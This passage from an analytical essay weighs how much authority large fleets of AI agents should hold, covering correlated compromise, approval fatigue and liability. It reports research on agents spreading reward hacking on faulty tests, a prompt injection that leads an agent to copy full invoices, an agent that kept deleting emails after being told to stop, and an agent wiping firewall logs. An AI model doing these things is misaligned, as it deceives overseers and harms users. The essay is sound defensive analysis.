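A system passes the test if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a second limit, the company has explicitly allowed every link, and no group of agents can combine their powers in a forbidden way. In Parisel's example, one agent submits evidence to a second, which decides whether the first gets access to a restricted release. Each agent's permissions, including those it can reach through the other, span a distance of about 0.22, below the example's limit of 0.5. A review of each agent's permissions might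 find nothing wrong, but the theory flags the pair because the agent asking for access can influence the agent that grants it.

The weights and limits are policy choices, not measurements of risk. A company could count its most sensitive resources three times as much as ordinary ones instead of twice, and no experiment has established which is better. The theory also hasn't been tested in the field. Parisel's only example is an invented company, so we don't know how many of the links flagged by the theory would be dangerous in practice, or how much useful work a company would lose by removing them.

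The distance formula also leaves out what an agent can do to a resource. The distance between reading a customer database and deleting it is zero, because both actions affect the same resource. Companies would still need ordinary permission checks to distinguish them.

The theory can be too strict as well. It assumes that influence runs both ways whenever two agents can communicate, even if one only sends tasks to the other. In a company where every agent can message every other, each agent's effective autonomy could include almost everything that any of them can do. The company could make the messages safer by limiting them to an invoice number and an amount, and agents could still share the information they need. But Parisel's map would show the same links, because it doesn't yet account for filters on messages.

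## What should decide how much autonomy agents get as their numbers grow?

When a company runs hundreds of agents, its possible losses depend on what the agents share as well as on what each one may do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 1,000 agents and that attackers have a 0.1% chance of compromising each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that they compromise at least one is:

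1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

If a company runs 1,000 agents, each with an independent 0.001 chance of being compromised in a year, its expected loss depends on how much each agent can access. If each agent has separate authority and the company loses an amount L for each one compromised, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × L, or L a year. If all the agents share one credential that gives access to everything, the company loses 1,000L as soon as one is compromised. The chance of that happening in a year is about 63.2%, so the expected loss is about 632L, although each agent is as hard to attack as before.

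| Agents | Chance of at least one compromise | Expected loss with separate authority | Expected loss with one shared credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1L | 9.5L |
| 1,000 | 63% | L | 632L |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10L | About 10,000L |

If each agent has separate authority, ten times as many agents means ten times the expected loss. If they share a credential, going from 100 agents to 1,000 raises the expected loss 66-fold, because each new agent increases both the amount that could be lost and the chance of losing it all. If the company divided its 1,000 agents into ten groups, each with its own credential, the expected loss would fall from 632L to about 95L.

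The real gap is probably wider, because the 0.1% would not stay fixed. When agents share a credential, an attacker gains far more by compromising any one of them, which justifies more effort.

### One flaw in every agent

Suppose instead that the agents have separate credentials but run on the same model, and that attackers have a 0.1% chance each year of finding a flaw that lets them compromise all 1,000. The expected loss is still L, but the company loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and loses 1,000L in the other. If the agents failed independently, it would lose more than 5L only about once in 1,700 years.

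A company that can afford to lose L every year may not survive losing 1,000L at once. Ordinary security problems, such as shared passwords and slow patching, usually hurt one organisation at a time. They can become catastrophic when thousands of organisations depend on the same thing, especially if hospitals, banks and power companies all lose control of their agents on the same day. NotPetya, a smaller example, reached Maersk and many other companies through one tax program.

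Using two models reduces the worst loss. If half the agents ran on each model and the flaws were independent, the expected loss would still be L, but a single flaw would cause a loss of 500L instead of 1,000L. In practice, different models can share weaknesses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by the evaluator Trajectory Labs that used attacks tuned to an older Anthropic model. The attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran with full access, though Anthropic's newer models resisted almost all of them.

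### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also fail together because they read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The only way to pass was to cheat, which the instructions forbade.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, and Vaid made one agent in each network cheat in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating reached 30% after a few rounds.

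Vaid measured cheating, which helped the agents pass their tests, whereas a planted instruction to steal data would not help them with their work. The networks also used only one model, and on a second problem none of the agents cheated. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat. We therefore can't use the 44% to estimate how fast an attack would spread, but it is a reason to doubt the first calculation's assumption that connected agents fail independently.

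The experiments also suggest what might slow the spread of cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in a shared record still cheated. Marking bad work as rejected isn't enough, so a company may need to remove it from shared records. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second.

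### Low-risk tasks or narrow authority?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. Organisations that go ahead should give each agent its own identity and keys, expand its access in stages and reduce it after failures.

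This is sensible advice for a new technology, but it is hard to judge an agent's risk from its task. Cline's agent only sorted bug reports, for example, but an attacker could use it to reach the keys for publishing Cline's software. A better test would be the largest loss an attacker could cause through the agent, including through any systems and other agents it can influence.

Experts from AI companies, governments and universities who met in Singapore in May 2026 put more weight on the agent's authority. They agreed that an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires, and that any increase should need explicit authorisation. An agent could then do risky work, but it would hold the dangerous permission only while it needed it. As with Progent, someone still has to decide whether each increase is justified.

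Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October that companies should treat AI models like company insiders (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Companies already limit what powerful employees can do and log their actions, because anyone with access can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Nadella wrote that companies should treat a model as compromised from the outset and restrict it accordingly (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI*). He would keep the controls outside the model, avoid relying on a single model for anything important, and make sure an authorised person can always stop a model mid-task.

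The comparison with employees is useful because containment still works when a model's resistance to attack fails. But the comparison understates the danger of having many agents, because a thousand copies of one model are more likely than a thousand employees to all fall for the same message.

Agents also act faster than employees, so an authorised person may not notice a problem in time to stop it. A company with many agents therefore needs software that can stop them automatically, without the model's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher whose agent kept deleting messages from her inbox after she told it to stop.

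### The cost of waiting

The best argument for deploying agents faster is that they could help defenders. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that attackers were using AI to find and exploit flaws sooner, which gives defenders less time to respond. It said AI could help defenders decide which patches are most urgent, sort through alerts and respond to several incidents at once. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders.

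Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company takes 20 days to install an urgent patch and attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of exploiting the flaw. The delay creates about a 2% chance of a breach. An agent that installs the patch in one day would cut that to 0.1%. If a breach through the agent would do as much damage as one through the flaw, the company is safer with the agent unless the agent's permissions add more than about 1.9 percentage points of risk per patch.

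The losses may not be the same, though, because an agent that can patch every computer can also damage them all. In another of the Five Eyes agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to let AI act alone only when the action is narrow, preapproved and reversible. Disconnecting one suspicious laptop would qualify, and Maersk already had software that did this in 2018. Restoring a whole system from a backup would need a person's approval. This seems a good compromise for defenders, since it lets AI act quickly where speed matters most and mistakes do the least harm.

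Delay also has a drawback outside security, because overly cautious companies give up useful work if models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that they can. Between August and December 2025, the success rate of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, doubled on its own staff's hardest tasks, while the average number of times people intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic benefits when customers use agents more, and success at ordinary work is weak evidence that an agent can resist attackers.

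### What people approve

Many agents ask a person to approve an action before taking it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of these requests. Nearly all of those requests may have been safe, so Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding exercise in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

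An automated check that uses a model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome because it published the results while making the check its default, and testers may have been less careful than with their own code. But the difference is too large to dismiss. The testers rejected only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

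However, many agents could share any flaw in the automated check. Careless reviewers mostly make separate mistakes, but an attacker who finds a dangerous command that the check allows may be able to use it against every customer. In a separate test with artificial attacks, the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic improved it.

People also approve dangerous actions because the request leaves out important facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and nothing in the request shows that it contains more than the totals.

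The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

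More information seems to have helped the volunteers, although they took longer to decide. The study was small and exploratory, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Another way to reduce the burden is to let people set rules in advance. Yan studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions.

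Asking this group for approval less often, about 11 times per person instead of 18, didn't make them more careful. The share of the agent's overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who reviewed every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals of an agent's requests may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Some people turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

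People may pay more attention to a plan than to individual steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval as one way to interrupt users less. Many of the rejected plans were probably just unhelpful, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot attacks. An approved plan also offers little protection unless separate software stops the agent from departing from it.

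### Undo, delay and approval

Companies can't simply hire enough reviewers to approve every action. If 1,000 agents each took 100 actions a day, spending 16 seconds reviewing each one would take more than 440 hours a day, or a full day's work for about 55 people.

Most of those reviews may be unnecessary. In a sample of nearly a million actions, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If people reviewed only that share, there would be 800 requests a day, which one person could review in under eight hours at 33 seconds each. But Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands after far fewer requests. It would be better to have 16 people review 50 requests each, alongside their other work.

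The 0.8% figure is only a rough guide. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and nearly half of them involved software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version. Agents that send emails or make payments would probably take irreversible actions more often.

A company could use approval for actions that are harmful and hard to reverse, and rely on other controls for the rest, for example:

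| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Sort mail or draft a reply | Yes | Let the agent act and keep a log |
| Edit a shared document | Yes, if it keeps earlier versions | Let the agent act, but don't let it delete those versions |
| Pay a known supplier | Usually, until the money leaves | Delay the payment for a day |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Have an employee phone the supplier |
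| Send customer records outside the company | No | Require approval or forbid it |
| Delete logs or backups | No | Require approval or forbid it |

Delaying agents' actions can reveal patterns that reviewers could miss when approving each action individually. If an attacker steers 50 agents into paying the same new account, each payment may look reasonable by itself, but the pattern would be obvious in a list of pending payments. The agents can also keep working while the payments wait. Delay is a poor choice for urgent work, such as disconnecting an infected computer.

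The means of undoing an agent's action must be out of the agent's reach. One copy of Maersk's directory survived NotPetya because the malware could not reach it. Some losses, such as a thief reading a stolen document, cannot be undone. Reversible steps can also lead to an irreversible one, as in Hossain's example, where the agent copied the invoices before asking to send them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show whether the user can recover from the action, which would help reviewers decide which requests need the most attention.

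Experienced users already seem to rely less on approvals and more on watching what the agent does. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching can work well for one programmer with one agent, but it is less likely to work for a manager with 1,000 agents.

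### What a clean record proves

The Five Eyes agencies and the experts who met in Singapore both want agents to gain autonomy gradually as they prove reliable. A good record is some evidence of reliability. If a company runs 1,000 independent agents for a year without a compromise, and would have noticed one, it can be 95% confident that each agent's yearly chance of being compromised is below about 0.3%.

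The same year is much weaker evidence about a flaw that all the agents share, because it counts as one trial instead of 1,000. Even if attackers had a 50% chance each year of finding such a flaw, the company would have a 50% chance of a year without an incident. Adding more agents would not improve the evidence about this worst case.

An agent's clean record can also become out of date as soon as a company gives it more authority because of that record. An agent that has handled small payments safely for a year may attract new attackers once it can approve large ones. Companies should therefore keep some limits however well their agents perform. For example, a cap on the total that all agents can pay in an hour would limit the damage from an undiscovered flaw they share.

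### Who pays for too much authority?

The company that gives an agent its permissions often doesn't bear the whole loss. Thieves used Drift's stolen tokens to copy the records of Salesloft's customers. The attack on Trivy exposed data from EU bodies that had no control over how Aqua ran the project.

Suppose that each year, broad permissions save a company $50,000 but add a 1% chance of a breach that would cost the company $1 million and its customers $9 million. The company's expected loss is $10,000, so the permissions look like a good deal to the company. But the total expected loss, including customers' losses, is $100,000, twice what the company saves. If the law made the company pay for its customers' losses, it would have a reason to narrow the permissions.

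Liability is less effective when nobody can show who caused the loss. The Five Eyes agencies describe a group of agents that jointly make an error while approving payments and leave logs too fragmented to show which agent was at fault. They advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. Liability also has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt long before it paid its customers $9 million.

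Constantin reports that Nadella argues a company that uses a model is still responsible, whatever assurances the model's provider gives. Microsoft sells AI to other companies, so it has an interest in this view. The argument is fair for permissions, which the customer controls, but much less fair for a flaw inside a model, which thousands of customers may share and none can fix. The dispute over Microsoft's RC4 setting raised the same problem. It would make sense to hold customers responsible for granting excessive authority and developers responsible for flaws they should have found or failed to fix.

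Insurers could encourage better security sooner than courts, for instance by charging more when a company's agents share a credential. But insurance works best when losses are independent. If each of an insurer's 1,000 customers had an independent 0.1% chance of losing L in a year, the insurer would pay out about L in an average year. If they all used the same model, one flaw could cost the insurer 1,000L. It would need very large reserves, or it might exclude such events, leaving customers uninsured against the worst losses. Insurers also have few reported attacks on agents to base their prices on.

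To assign responsibility, a court or insurer needs to know which agent acted and who authorised it. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is exploring how existing methods for identifying users, checking their credentials and granting permissions could apply to agents. If each agent has its own identity, a company can cut off one compromised agent without stopping the others.

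Knowing an agent's identity doesn't tell you who influenced it, so a useful standard would also cover records of what the agent read before it acted. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, so it may have the most effect if insurers and large customers require it.
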